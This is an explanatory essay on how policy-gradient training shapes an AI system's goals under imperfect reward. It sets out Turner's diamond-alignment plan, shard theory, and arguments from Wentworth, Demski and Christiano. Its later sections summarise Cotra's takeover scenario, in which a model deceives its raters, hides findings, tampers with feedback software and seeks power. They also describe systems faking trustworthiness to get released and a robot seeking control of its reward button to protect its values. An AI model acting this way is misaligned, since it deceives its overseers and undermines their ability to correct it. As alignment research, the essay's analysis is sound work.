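# Which concepts become an AI system's goals when reward tracks them only imperfectly

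## How a reward changes a network, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by scoring what it does. The system tries something, a person or a program returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make whatever scored well more likely. The reward doesn't indicate why the behavior scored well. If trainers reward a robot for walking up to diamonds, and the diamonds are the only shiny things in the training room, a robot that walks up to shiny things would earn the same rewards, and nobody could tell the two robots apart in that room.

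Trainers usually want the system to care about something particular, called the intended concept (here, diamonds). A proxy is a different concept that agrees with the intended one, or with the reward, in most training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. The reward can also be wrong, for example when the person scoring the robot looks away or mistakes cut glass for diamond. The labelling process is whatever actually produces the reward, including any mistakes. Because of these mistakes, the reward tracks diamonds in most episodes but not all. AI safety researchers have argued since 2022, often in the comment threads of web forums, about which concept ends up steering the trained system.

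### Having a concept and being moved by it

The systems discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. A network's policy is its rule for turning observations into probabilities of actions. Grosse and Ba give a very simple example in *Lecture 20* of a University of Toronto course. The network receives an image of a handwritten digit, and its action is to name a digit. The reward is 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each image, the policy assigns a probability to each of the ten possible names.

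A policy gradient is a training method that changes the weights so that actions followed by higher reward become more probable. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the classic version, REINFORCE. The network samples an action from its own probabilities and receives a reward. Each weight then changes in proportion to the reward times a measure of how much increasing that weight would raise the probability of the action just taken. Williams proved that, on average, these changes point in a direction that increases expected reward. The algorithm needs no model of where the reward comes from and no record of past rewards.

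Grosse and Ba compare the REINFORCE update with the update used in ordinary supervised training, where the network is given the right answer every time. The two look nearly the same. In their example, a network classifies images of digits. The supervised update pushes it towards the correct digit, but the REINFORCE update pushes it towards whichever digit it guessed, scaled by the reward. A wrong guess earns 0 and changes nothing, so a network that never guesses "7" learns nothing from images of sevens.

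A representation is an internal pattern of activity that stands for something, such as "a diamond is here". Networks can acquire representations without any reward. For instance, a network trained to predict the missing parts of pictures may come to represent diamonds, because doing so helps it predict pictures of jewellery. A network can represent diamonds without seeking them, just as a museum guard may recognise a Vermeer as well as an art thief does without wanting to take it. A representation is goal-like if it also steers the network's actions towards what it stands for, and the dispute is about how a representation comes to do this.

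### The diamond proposal

Most of the argument has centred on one example. In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher with a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, published *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story about how fairly simple training might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds because, unlike human values, they are not complicated. Making diamonds is the only aim, so the story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone. Turner said that he was making up details, that he did not expect advanced AI to arrive this way, and that he was not trying to get an AI that maximises diamonds above all else. He wanted to know whether a plan this basic has a fatal flaw.

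The plan begins with pretraining. A large network learns to predict images, text and other raw data, which should teach it many concepts, including "diamond". It then learns to control a robot by imitating recordings of people in a simulator. Turner would include many diamonds in both datasets, and some of the recordings would show people walking to a diamond because they want it. By the end of this stage, the robot can move around, has the concept of a diamond, and sometimes approaches diamonds in imitation of those people.

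Trainers then use a policy gradient to reward the robot when it goes near a diamond. Early on, they swap other things in for the diamond (a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object) and penalise the robot for approaching those. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 such trials. Harder tasks follow, such as simulated chess and increasingly difficult mazes, and each completed task ends with the robot near a diamond and receiving a reward. The prediction training continues throughout.

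Turner hopes the early updates will attach the robot's decisions to the diamond concept it already has. This would produce what he calls a diamond-shard, an influence on decisions that past reward formed and that certain situations activate. He warns that the updates could instead attach the decisions to "go to gems", "go to shiny objects" or just "go to objects". The swapped-in objects are meant to prevent this by creating distinguishing episodes, in which two candidate goals lead to different actions. For example, a robot drawn to shiny things walks up to the sapphire, while one drawn to diamonds stays put.

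### The arithmetic of a single choice

Suppose the robot faces one decision, to approach the thing in front of it or not, and some fixed list of concepts feeds into that decision. Write $f_i = 1$ if concept $i$ is active and $f_i = 0$ if it is not, and let $w_i$ be the pull of concept $i$ on the action. The robot approaches with probability

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

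The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any total pull into a probability. A total of zero gives $p = 0.5$, a large positive total gives a probability near 1, and a large negative total gives a probability near 0. Here $f_i$ represents having the concept in mind, and $w_i$ represents being moved by it.

For a unit of exactly this kind, Williams gives the update after one trial as a small constant times the reward, times $(y - p)$, times $f_i$, where $y$ is 1 if the robot approached and 0 if it did not. The average follows in one line. With probability $p$ the robot approaches, and the weight moves by $r_{\text{act}}(1-p)f_i$. With probability $1-p$ it stays, and the weight moves by $-r_{\text{not}}\,p\,f_i$. Weight each by its probability, add them, and average over episodes:

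$$\text{expected update to } w_i \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,\times\,(r_{\text{act}} - r_{\text{not}})\,\times\, f_i\,\big].$$

There are three factors here, and much of the later argument is about which of them matters most.

The last factor, $f_i$, measures how often the concept is active. A concept that is inactive in an episode gets no update from it, whatever the reward. Suppose a new policy approaches everything with probability 0.5 and every approach earns the same reward. The first update to a concept active in 10 of 1,000 episodes is then a hundredth the size of the update to a concept active in all of them.

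The middle factor is the difference in reward between the actions while the concept is active. If the robot earns the same reward whether it approaches or stays, the average update is zero, however large that reward is. A single trial can still change the weights, because the robot gets credit for whatever it happened to do, and these changes cancel only over many trials. Williams allows the trainer to subtract a running estimate of the usual reward before each update. This does not change the average update, and many practitioners believe it improves learning.

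That leaves $p(1-p)$, which measures how undecided the policy still is. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much, at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$. The same average comes from very different individual trials. If approaching earns a reward of 1, a robot at $p = 0.99$ gets, on average, 99 updates of 0.01 in 100 trials, whereas a robot at $p = 0.01$ gets one update of 0.99, and none if training stops before it first approaches.

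The same pattern holds with more than two actions, where a function called the softmax replaces the sigmoid and turns a list of scores into probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives the general rule, in which each action's update scales with its advantage, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average. Learning from single samples also divides the update by the action's probability, which is why the one rare approach above produced such a large update. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) calculates the size of one such update and finds that it is largest when the network takes an action it had given almost no probability while giving another almost all of it, and very small when the network takes an action it had already given a high probability.

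A policy that spreads its probability over several actions therefore learns faster than one that puts nearly all of it on a single action, even when that action is the wrong one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) quantifies this for one-step choices. After $t$ updates, the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but the guarantee contains a constant that depends on the lowest probability the policy ever gives to the best action, and therefore on the policy's starting point. Turner's robot starts with an advantage because imitation has already taught it to approach diamonds some of the time.

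The quantity $p(1-p)$ is a property of the whole decision, not of any one concept. If "diamond" has already made the robot nearly certain to approach, every other concept active at that moment also gets only a small update. This effect is called gradient starvation.

### The formula applied to the robot

Suppose that of 1,000 episodes, 500 contain a diamond, 250 a sapphire and 250 a chair. Approaching the diamond earns 1, approaching anything else earns −1, and staying put earns 0. All the pulls start at zero, so initially $p = 0.5$ in every episode.

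| Concept | Episodes in which it is active | Average of reward difference × activity | First expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond | 500 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| shiny | 750 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| object | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The update increases the weight on "diamond" most. It increases the weight on "shiny" half as much, though no trainer meant to reward shininess. The weight on "object" does not change, even though "object" is the most active of the three concepts, because approaching objects in general yields no reward on average. After this update, the policy approaches sapphires slightly more readily than before, even though every approach to a sapphire lost reward. Further training corrects this, because approaching sapphires is still penalized and the weight on "object" becomes negative.

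If all 1,000 episodes contain diamonds, with no sapphires or chairs, all three concepts get a first update of 0.25. The formula can't distinguish the concepts without episodes that separate them, so any preference the network ends up with must come from how strongly each concept was active, how much influence it had beforehand, or chance.

### What the formula leaves out

All of this is an idealisation. The biggest liberty is the fixed list of concepts, each either on or off. In a deep network the concepts are themselves the output of earlier layers, and reward changes those layers too. Grosse and Ba carry this in their update as a chain-rule term, the rate at which the scores change when a weight further down changes. If $\theta$ is a weight that helps to compute concept $i$, its share of the update that runs through that concept is

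$$p(1-p)\,\times\,(r_{\text{act}} - r_{\text{not}})\,\times\, w_i\,\times\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

The new term is $w_i$, which means that reward changes a concept in proportion to the pull the concept already has on the action. Reward does not refine a concept with no pull, though the prediction training that Turner keeps running may still improve it. Because the update to $w_i$ depends on how active the concept is, and the update to the concept depends on $w_i$, each can amplify the other. A small head start may then grow in a way that the fixed-concept formula does not capture.

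A real robot also takes many steps before any reward arrives. Williams has a version for this case, which adds up what each step would have contributed and multiplies the sum by a single reward at the end of the episode. Everything the robot did on the way gets credit, whether or not it was useful. If the robot turned away from a wall shortly before it found the diamond, "near a wall, turn" gets a little stronger. If turning made no difference to the reward, such accidents cancel out over enough episodes, but 50 might not be enough.

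Finally, training may have more than one possible end point. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) studies softmax policies that learn from a log of past choices. It proves that gradient ascent on a broad class of objectives can run into plateaus, and shows that for one standard method the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even with a single situation and noise-free rewards. A local maximum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, so where training stops depends partly on where it begins. Turner's robot learns from its own fresh attempts rather than a log, so the result does not carry over directly, but it counts against assuming that enough training always leads to the same policy.

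### Three meanings of "rarely rewarded"

People on different sides say that some concept would rarely be rewarded, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

They may mean that the concept is rarely active. "Diamond inside a locked case" might come up in only 10 of 1,000 episodes. That alone would make its first update small, and it would fall behind concepts that come up more often.

Or the concept may be active all the time while the trainers reward something correlated with it, as with "shiny". The formula includes only whether the concept was active and whether acting was rewarded, not what the reward was for. A concept that no one intended to reward can therefore get half the update that the intended concept gets, as in the table, or the full amount, as in the room with only diamonds.

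Reward may also be scarce overall, as in a long maze with a single reward at the end. If approaching affects reward in only one episode in a hundred, chosen at random, every update in the table shrinks a hundredfold, but "diamond" still gets twice as much as "shiny". This slows learning without favouring either concept. Luck matters more, though, because a handful of rewarded episodes may not be a fair sample, and a robot that never reaches the end of the maze learns nothing from reward.

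An argument that holds for one of these meanings can fail for another. For example, a concept that rarely comes up is at a disadvantage to its rivals, but one that trainers never reward on purpose may not be.

### The three positions

The formula gives the direction of the next small step. Researchers disagree about where thousands of these steps lead when the network's concepts change during training and some of the rewards are wrong.

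One view, which John Wentworth put to Turner in the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, is that the concept closest to the actual reward signal becomes the goal, because acting on it still earns reward in episodes where the labelling process departs from the intended concept. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope hold that reward strengthens whatever was already active and steering the robot when the reward arrived, so a diamond concept in use from the start can survive a fair number of labelling mistakes. A third view is that the network settles on whichever adequate concept it learns first or finds simplest given what it already knows.

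## The case that the concept closest to the reward signal wins

The first version of Turner's plan assumed that a rule like "approach if there is a diamond" would perfectly separate the approaches that earn reward from those that don't. Wentworth thought most of the story was right, but he called this assumption a fatal flaw. When the people giving the rewards make mistakes, a representation of the labelling process correctly predicts which action will be rewarded, and the diamond concept does not. Wentworth expected the reverse to happen rarely, and only because of random noise. So once a network represents how people assign the labels, reward should strengthen that representation more than it strengthens "diamond".

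### Fakes that earn reward

Turner asked what damage imperfect rewards would do. He suggested that if he pressed the reward button for 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones, the robot might just steer towards cut gems somewhat more strongly. Wentworth replied that a missed reward is generally not very dangerous. He was worried about rewards for things the trainers don't want, such as a fake diamond good enough to fool them.

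The formula for a single choice shows why the two mistakes have different effects. Staying put earns 0, so when the trainer forgets to reward an approach to a diamond, approaching also earns 0 and the episode favours neither action. If half the diamonds are cut, then with Turner's error rates the first update to "diamond" is nearly twice as large as the first update to "cut diamond".

Now suppose 50 of the 250 sapphires in the robot's 1,000 episodes are glass fakes that fool the trainer. Approaching a fake earns 1, as approaching a diamond does, and everything else stays the same.

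| Concept | Episodes in which it is active | Average of reward difference × activity | First expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks like a diamond | 550 | 0.55 | 0.1375 |
| diamond | 500 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| shiny | 750 | 0.35 | 0.0875 |
| object | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

A robot that approaches only real diamonds earns an average reward of 0.5 per episode, while one that approaches anything resembling a diamond earns 0.55. This 10% advantage for "looks like a diamond" persists because the diamond concept is inactive when the robot faces a fake, so it can't account for the extra 0.05. Some other concept has to become strong enough to move the robot on its own. Wentworth expected a better-matching concept's lead to grow exponentially, while Turner expected an effect roughly proportional to the errors.

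Trainers could add fakes they can recognise and penalise the robot for approaching them. If 50 of these replace 50 chairs, "looks like a diamond" falls to 0.5 and ties with "diamond". Wentworth accepted that this helps, depending on the ratio of correct to incorrect labels, but trainers can only penalise the fakes they notice. A narrower concept, "real diamond or a fake good enough to fool most people", would stay at 0.55. He thought a network might well have this concept before it receives any reward, because convincing fakes and real diamonds end up in similar jewellery.

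### Simple patterns in the mistakes

Quintin Pope thought Wentworth's argument required something extremely difficult for any neural learner. To represent the labelling process, the network would have to work out the hidden cause of its rewards from the rewards themselves. Humans learn about their brain's reward circuitry from neuroscience books rather than by noticing what feels good, and even neuroscientists don't usually devote themselves to activating it.

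When people do guess at a distant cause, Pope added, they usually guess wrong, as when they blame natural disasters on an angry god. He also pointed out that in practice, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps on samples of data, readily memorises exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding a more complex rule that explains them. A network trained this way might learn "diamond" plus a few odd cases.

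Wentworth partly accepted this and weakened his claim. He granted that the full labelling process may be too remote to learn early in training, but argued that a simple pattern in the labellers' mistakes is enough. His example was a robot hand that researchers had trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball, which only looked like grasping. It could learn this without modelling its judges, because they scored that position highly. The example supports Wentworth's weaker claim that a network can learn a pattern in human error, but it is not evidence that a network will come to represent the labelling process itself.

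Turner objected that the robot already has the diamond concept from pretraining and has no concept of being labelled. Wentworth answered that the network has to assemble goals such as "approach diamonds" and "produce diamonds" from simpler parts, like short sentences in its internal language. He thought Turner had underestimated the length of the sentence for the intended goal and overestimated the length of the alternatives, since "approach what looks like a diamond" is hardly longer than "approach diamonds".

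Wentworth usually starts by assuming that the trained system will pursue whatever generated its reward, then asks how well that matches what the trainers wanted. He can find problems this way even if every label is correct. Turner's robot earns reward for being near diamonds, so Wentworth doubted that it would ever think of making any. It might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding the robot for causing more diamond to exist.

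### Feedback can't count against an accurate model of the feedback

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, raised a similar worry in discussing wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the work the reward was for. Turner had argued that fears of wireheading rest on a misunderstanding, because reinforcement learning does not by definition produce reward-seekers. Demski agreed about the definition but worried that trainers can't use feedback to remove the problem. If one system accurately models the process that produces its reward and an equally competent system models something else, the first will predict the reward at least as well, so no training episode can count against it.

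Turner objected that a policy gradient doesn't choose between predictions of reward. But the formula for a single choice yields a version of Demski's claim that involves no predictions. At the start, when $p = 0.5$ in every episode, concepts differ only in the average shown in the table's third column. For any concept that is either on or off,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_{\text{act}} - r_{\text{not}})\,f\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_{\text{act}} - r_{\text{not}},\,0)\big],$$

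and the two sides are equal when the concept is on wherever acting pays and off wherever acting costs something. "Approaching this will earn reward" is such a concept, so no other on-or-off concept can get a larger first update. With the 50 fakes, the maximum is 0.55. "Looks like a diamond" reaches it too, because in those 1,000 episodes it is active exactly when approaching pays.

As that tie shows, an accurate model of the reward can't lose to other concepts, but it wins only if some episodes distinguish it from them, and episodes in the room with only diamonds never do. The inequality also applies only to concepts the network already has, and only to the first step of training.

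Demski gave an example of how trainers can miss a rival concept. If they penalise a system for tampering with the circuitry that delivers its reward, and reward it for leaving the circuitry alone, a system that manipulates the people giving the reward would still pass every test. He thought that trainers who can't write down precisely what they are trying to teach have probably left open an easy failure of this kind. Turner replied that the timing of rewards may matter more than their content, since values that form early could leave little signal for later ones.

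### From doing the task to changing the weights

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, described how doing a task affects the network. The system does the task, people believe that it did, it gets a high reward, and gradient descent selects for the behaviour. In most episodes these steps occur together. But people's judgements don't perfectly track what happened, so Christiano expected many training episodes in which some of the steps occur without the others. In those episodes, a model that cares only about doing the task scores lower than one that cares about people's judgements.

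Christiano denied that "do the task" and "get good ratings" are goals that fit the training data equally well and differ only afterwards. If getting good ratings scores higher during training, the question is whether training finds that goal. He thought that someone who can point to a higher-scoring policy that doesn't look very complicated has the stronger argument, and that it is unfair to put the whole burden of proof on that person.

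The argument doesn't favour every later step. A system that cared above all about being selected might sacrifice reward to get its own episodes into the training data. Suppose trainers tell the robot they will train on an attempt only if the robot misbehaves during it. If the robot misbehaves to be included, that attempt earns a low reward, and the update makes misbehaviour less likely. Attempts the trainers leave out don't affect the robot's behaviour. Christiano therefore expected training to favour whatever earns the most reward in the episodes used for training.

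In an argument with Richard Ngo, who doubted that reward is an easy goal to learn, Christiano gave roughly even odds that something like this would happen before AI systems become good enough to make human work on alignment obsolete. He also granted that a system pursuing reward directly may not score much better than one following a collection of rules of thumb, in which case it is hard to predict which of the two training will produce. He found comparisons with people, such as Pope's, less convincing because he doubted that human learning is just reinforcement learning driven by a reward circuit.

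### A system that understands its judges

The essay Christiano was defending, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), takes the argument much further. Cotra imagined a company that trains a single model, called Alex, with human feedback on a wide range of difficult tasks. She assumed that this method can produce a system able to do scientific research on its own, and that the company races ahead and takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She didn't necessarily believe the assumptions about the company, but she wanted to know what would happen without special efforts to prevent a takeover. Under all these assumptions, she thought a takeover more likely than not.

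Alex would know about its reward process, which Pope thought a network could hardly infer. Pope had said that humans learn about their reward circuitry by reading, and Alex could learn about its own training in the same way. It reads about machine learning, writes training code and spends much of its time with the people who rate it, who may tell it outright that it is a model in training. Cotra calls this situational awareness and compares Alex to a student of English literature who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. Pope's other observation, that neuroscientists who know about the reward circuitry don't make activating it their goal, still holds.

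Cotra expected such a system to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible and knowingly ignoring its trainers' intentions whenever the two conflict. For example, if the medieval Catholic Church were training Alex and Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, Alex would probably get more reward by hiding the discovery. If a modern company were doing the training, Alex might make the supply chain more efficient day to day, which managers would easily notice, while also making it more vulnerable to rare and costly shortages, a less visible risk.

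Honesty and obedience could at best earn as much reward as playing the game, and only if the training data contained no situation in which Alex could see that deception would earn more. A few such situations would be enough to favour playing the game and watching for the next chance to deceive. Cotra thought it risky to hope that gradient descent would be strong enough to produce a brilliant scientist but weak in exactly the way needed to keep that scientist honest.

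In the *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra considers several obvious remedies. Better-informed people could judge how Alex treats less-informed people, so that it learns not to flatter the ignorant, but Alex could still behave at all times as if the company's best-informed judges were watching. More varied training might even make things worse, because simple habits such as "do something reasonable" would no longer cover every case, and Alex would get more reward by working out what is rewarded in each new situation. Alex might also bypass its judges, for instance by changing their software so that a thumbs-down counts as a thumbs-up, though Cotra considers this more speculative. If Alex tried it once and nobody noticed, the reward would strengthen whatever had led Alex to try.

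She also said she would change her mind if researchers showed that a pretrained network recognises red, rewarded it for approaching red objects, and correctly predicted that it would approach purple ones instead. They would need to do this many times, in different domains. The test requires someone to predict a peculiar failure to maximise reward. But training can also miss the best policy for an ordinary reason, such as the network never trying the action that would have been rewarded.

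Cotra's conclusion is more about strategy than final goals. She thought Alex would play the training game and later seek power whether it valued reward for itself or as a means to something else. The essay therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a capable system will use an accurate model of its reward than to the claim that reward becomes its goal.

### Other goals that score just as well

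*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* restates the position with a causal diagram. A motivation gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. In the main example, a coding system's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. A system that wants only to pass the correct tests does fairly well, but it could earn more reward by also passing tests that contain mistakes and raising the other model's score. Training therefore favours another motivation over the one the developers intended.

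A system that seeks reward could get the maximum, but so could one with an unrelated long-term goal, if it saw high reward as a way to survive training and pursue that goal later. A system with a patchwork of narrower motives, one for each kind of task, could also get it. A mismatch between the reward and the developers' intentions is therefore evidence against the intended concept, but it doesn't establish which rival will replace it. Even the intended concept might survive, because success in training is, according to the essay, an important factor that can be outweighed by other influences, including what the network learned in pretraining.

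Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about reward itself. The features that make reward a plausible goal, such as its simplicity and its usefulness across many tasks, also belong to nearby goals like "have influence after deployment". Developers choose which models to release, so a system might give up some reward in a test to look trustworthy and get released. Christiano's argument against sacrificing reward covers only the updates during training, and developers' later choice of which models to release can favour a different goal. The essay says it is far from certain that any goal of this kind will emerge. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

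### What the position needs

Wentworth did not think his case depended on exponential growth. He listed several conditions and thought any one of them might be enough. For example, training might be long and varied, gradient descent might usually find the best policy available, or the proxy might be a more natural concept than the one the trainers intended.

All of these still require the better-matching concept to be available, since reward can't strengthen a concept that is never active. Wentworth's case therefore becomes much stronger when he retreats from the whole labelling process to simple error patterns. A robot that can see is likely to have some notion of what diamonds look like, but it would probably develop a notion of its trainer's attention span much later, if at all.

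Training must also continue until the system tries the actions that reveal the difference. If the robot has a 1% chance of approaching each fake and meets 50 of them, the chance that it approaches at least one is about 40%. If it approaches none, it never learns that fakes earn reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without certain kinds of cheating because they never tried them. Early penalties can have a similar effect, because a system that gets caught cheating a few times may stop before it discovers a subtler version that would have worked.

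Finally, the mismatches have to follow a pattern that some concept can capture. If a trainer accidentally reverses the sign of the reward in a random 2% of episodes, every average in the table shrinks by 4% and the order of the concepts stays the same. Convincing fakes, by contrast, share a feature that the network can detect. Wentworth and Cotra both expect most human mistakes to follow a pattern, which is plausible for flattery or for complicated research that people struggle to judge. It is less obvious for Turner's early trials, in which a person watches whether a robot walks up to an object, at most 1,000 times.

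## The shard-theory case that reward strengthens what was already active

Turner and Pope first consider how reward changes a network, then ask what the system will want. In their view, the change to the weights mostly builds on whatever the network was already computing when it took the rewarded action. They call this approach shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reward has left behind, such as the diamond-shard. Some shards are too trivial to count as values, such as a pull towards doughnuts that appears only when doughnuts are around.

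### Reward as a cause of updates

Turner made the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He describes someone who eats pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as expecting a fun evening, remembering that the pizza shop is close, or lifting the slice. The person becomes more likely to think and act the same way next time. The thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" gets stronger only if the person was thinking it. Turner therefore concludes that the most direct way to become a reward-seeker is to already be acting for the sake of reward.

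Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without eating the pizza to eating the pizza without getting the reward. He doesn't expect reward to be the main goal of systems trained by reinforcement learning, though he thinks intelligent ones will probably care about it a little.

His machine example is a robot that puts away trash while a person presses a reward button. The robot is handling trash when the rewards arrive, so they strengthen its habits of recognising trash and picking it up. Suppose it later learns what the button does. Pressing the button would put away no trash and would train the robot to press it more, so a robot that cares about putting away trash has no reason to press it. Pope remarked that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone changing its values. He called this power-seeking rather than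 reward-seeking, but the trainers would still have reason to worry.

One objection is that the robot might think early on, "If putting this away leads to reward, pick it up". Turner answers that a robot working in a blue room could equally think, "If putting this away leads to my seeing a blue wall, pick it up", and nobody expects that. The comparison works for a single room, but if the robot works in many rooms, wall colour stops predicting reward while expected reward stays relevant. Turner concedes something close to this when he says that training on a broad range of tasks may strengthen reward-focused thinking, because each specific skill is strengthened only in its own tasks.

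He also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce systems that want it. Training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies the reward, such as shininess in a room where only the diamonds shine. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their main aim. These examples show that selection alone doesn't determine what a system wants, but they don't address Wentworth's case of the fake diamonds, where the reward doesn't always match the goal during training.

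Some algorithms do come with a guarantee of finding the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state of the world is, and repeatedly updates every entry:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug, cocaine, on the other side of the world. Suppose it gives a reward of 1,000, lies 100 steps away, and $\gamma = 0.99$. After enough updates, the estimated value at home of going to get the drug is $1{,}000 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 366$. Staying at home for a reward of 1 per step forever is worth only 100, so an agent following the algorithm would leave to get the drug.

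Value iteration can do this because it has the rewards for every state and action, including untried ones, whereas a policy gradient learns only from what the system actually did. Turner adds that no real system could try everything, since some actions would destroy it. This holds for people and expensive robots, but a simulated robot that walks off a cliff can be restarted many times.

### One episode with a diamond

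Suppose Turner's robot is standing near a wall with a diamond in front of it. Training on recordings of people has already given "diamond" a pull of 1 and "shiny" a pull of 0.2. The concept "near a wall" is also active but has no pull. The pulls add up to 1.2, so the robot approaches with probability $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$. It approaches and earns a reward of 1.

For each concept, the REINFORCE update is the reward times $(1 - 0.77) = 0.23$ times the concept's activity. The table leaves out the small constant that scales every update. Its last column multiplies 0.23 by the concept's pull, and this product determines how strongly the reward changes the earlier weights that compute the concept.

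| Concept | Active? | Pull before | Change in pull | Effect on the weights that compute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diamond | yes | 1.0 | +0.23 | 0.23 |
| shiny | yes | 0.2 | +0.23 | 0.05 |
| near a wall | yes | 0 | +0.23 | 0 |
| the trainer will reward this | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The concept of being rewarded gains no pull because the robot wasn't using it, which supports Turner. But "near a wall" gains as much pull as "diamond", although it had no part in the decision, because this update only required a concept to be active. Only the last column depends on which concepts were steering the robot, and there "diamond" has a large advantage from the start.

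Turner originally claimed in the essay that policy gradients reinforce the computations that came before the reward. In November 2022 he wrote in a correction that this isn't true in general, and he revised the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He still thinks it is easier to change a network in ways that use concepts it already has. For example, an animal that runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals.

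Separating "diamond" from "near a wall" takes more episodes. In the next one, the robot might approach a sapphire near the same wall and earn −1. This weakens the influence of "shiny" and "near a wall" on its behavior but leaves "diamond" unchanged, because that concept was inactive. Turner expects few other concepts to be both active in the robot and able to distinguish the approaches that earn reward from those that don't. He mentions a suggestion by Charles Foster, another contributor to shard theory, to put a written "diamond" label under the stone to make the robot's diamond representation more active. This might well help, but trainers would also have to put the label under some sapphires, or the robot could learn to approach labels.

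When the robot later solves a maze, the reward strengthens both its maze-solving habits and its pursuit of diamonds. Since every task ends with a diamond, Turner expects the diamond-shard to gain the most overall. One commenter wrote the idea as a formula, in which the policy for an observation $o$ is

$$\pi(o) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i a_i(o)\, b_i(o)\Big).$$

The number $a_i(o)$ is how strongly the situation activates shard $i$, and $b_i(o)$ is the list of scores the shard gives to the possible actions. When the robot enters its first maze, training can improve the diamond-shard's scores for mazes. It can instead build a new maze-solving shard unrelated to diamonds and lower $a_{\text{diamond}}$ whenever the robot is in a maze. If training builds unrelated shards like this in enough tasks, the diamond-shard could lose all its influence.

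Turner didn't find the commenter's proposed mechanism very plausible, but agreed that the diamond-shard could lose influence in some way. He thought this was a matter of degree, and that people who take up a fun new activity don't usually lose their other important values. He was also content for the robot to care about games and other things, so long as it still made diamonds.

### Imperfect labels early in training

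Turner's reply to Wentworth depends on the order of events. When the first rewards arrive, the robot knows about diamonds from pretraining but has never seen anyone label its behaviour. It also doesn't know that it is in training, so it can't approach diamonds merely to look good. Turner calls the early updates "honest" because they act on the robot's real tendencies.

Turner accepts that trainers will make mistakes, such as a slip of the hand that rewards the robot for turning away from a wall. If this happens 10 times while the robot earns 250 correct rewards, the bad habit is rewarded 4% as often as the good one. He thinks the strength of the intended value varies smoothly with the quality of the labels, except when the labels are very poor, in which case the diamond-shard might never form or might be too weak to influence planning. He doesn't derive the smooth relationship, which is plausible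 for slips of the hand but much less obvious for convincing fakes.

Turner also questioned what counts as a perfect label. Wentworth's criticism assumes that the ideal trainer rewards exactly those approaches that end at a real diamond. For Turner, the ideal rewards are whichever ones produce a robot that values diamonds, and these might be different. He agreed that trainers may need considerable skill to give good feedback in the situations the robot meets. But he thought they don't need a reward that would stay correct in every situation a very intelligent system could imagine, and he considered it hopeless to look for one.

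Wentworth replies that the network has to assemble its goals from simpler parts, which reduces the head start that pretraining gives the intended goal. "Approach diamonds" requires a concept of the robot itself, or of the body it controls, as well as of a diamond, so a goal based on a simple pattern in the trainers' mistakes may be just as easy to build.

Turner's plan has a reasonable answer for approaching diamonds, because the robot has already imitated people walking up to them. Imitation has combined the parts and given them some influence over the robot's behaviour before any reward arrives. Fakes may also do less harm at first than Wentworth feared. A fake that fools the trainers could well activate the robot's own diamond concept, so that the robot approaches it by mistake and the reward strengthens "diamond". The robot can treat "diamond" and "looks like a diamond" differently only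 once it recognises fakes that its trainers can't. By then the diamond concept has a strong influence on its behaviour, though this doesn't guarantee that the influence will last.

Wentworth's doubt that the robot would ever think of making diamonds is harder to answer. Turner said he could add diamond-making to the tasks, but expected it to arise anyway from a general drive to acquire diamonds. He said he would like to see Dyson swarms, vast arrays of solar collectors around a star, although nobody ever rewarded him for building one. The example shows that learned values can extend to things far from any past reward, but not that they will extend in the direction the trainers want.

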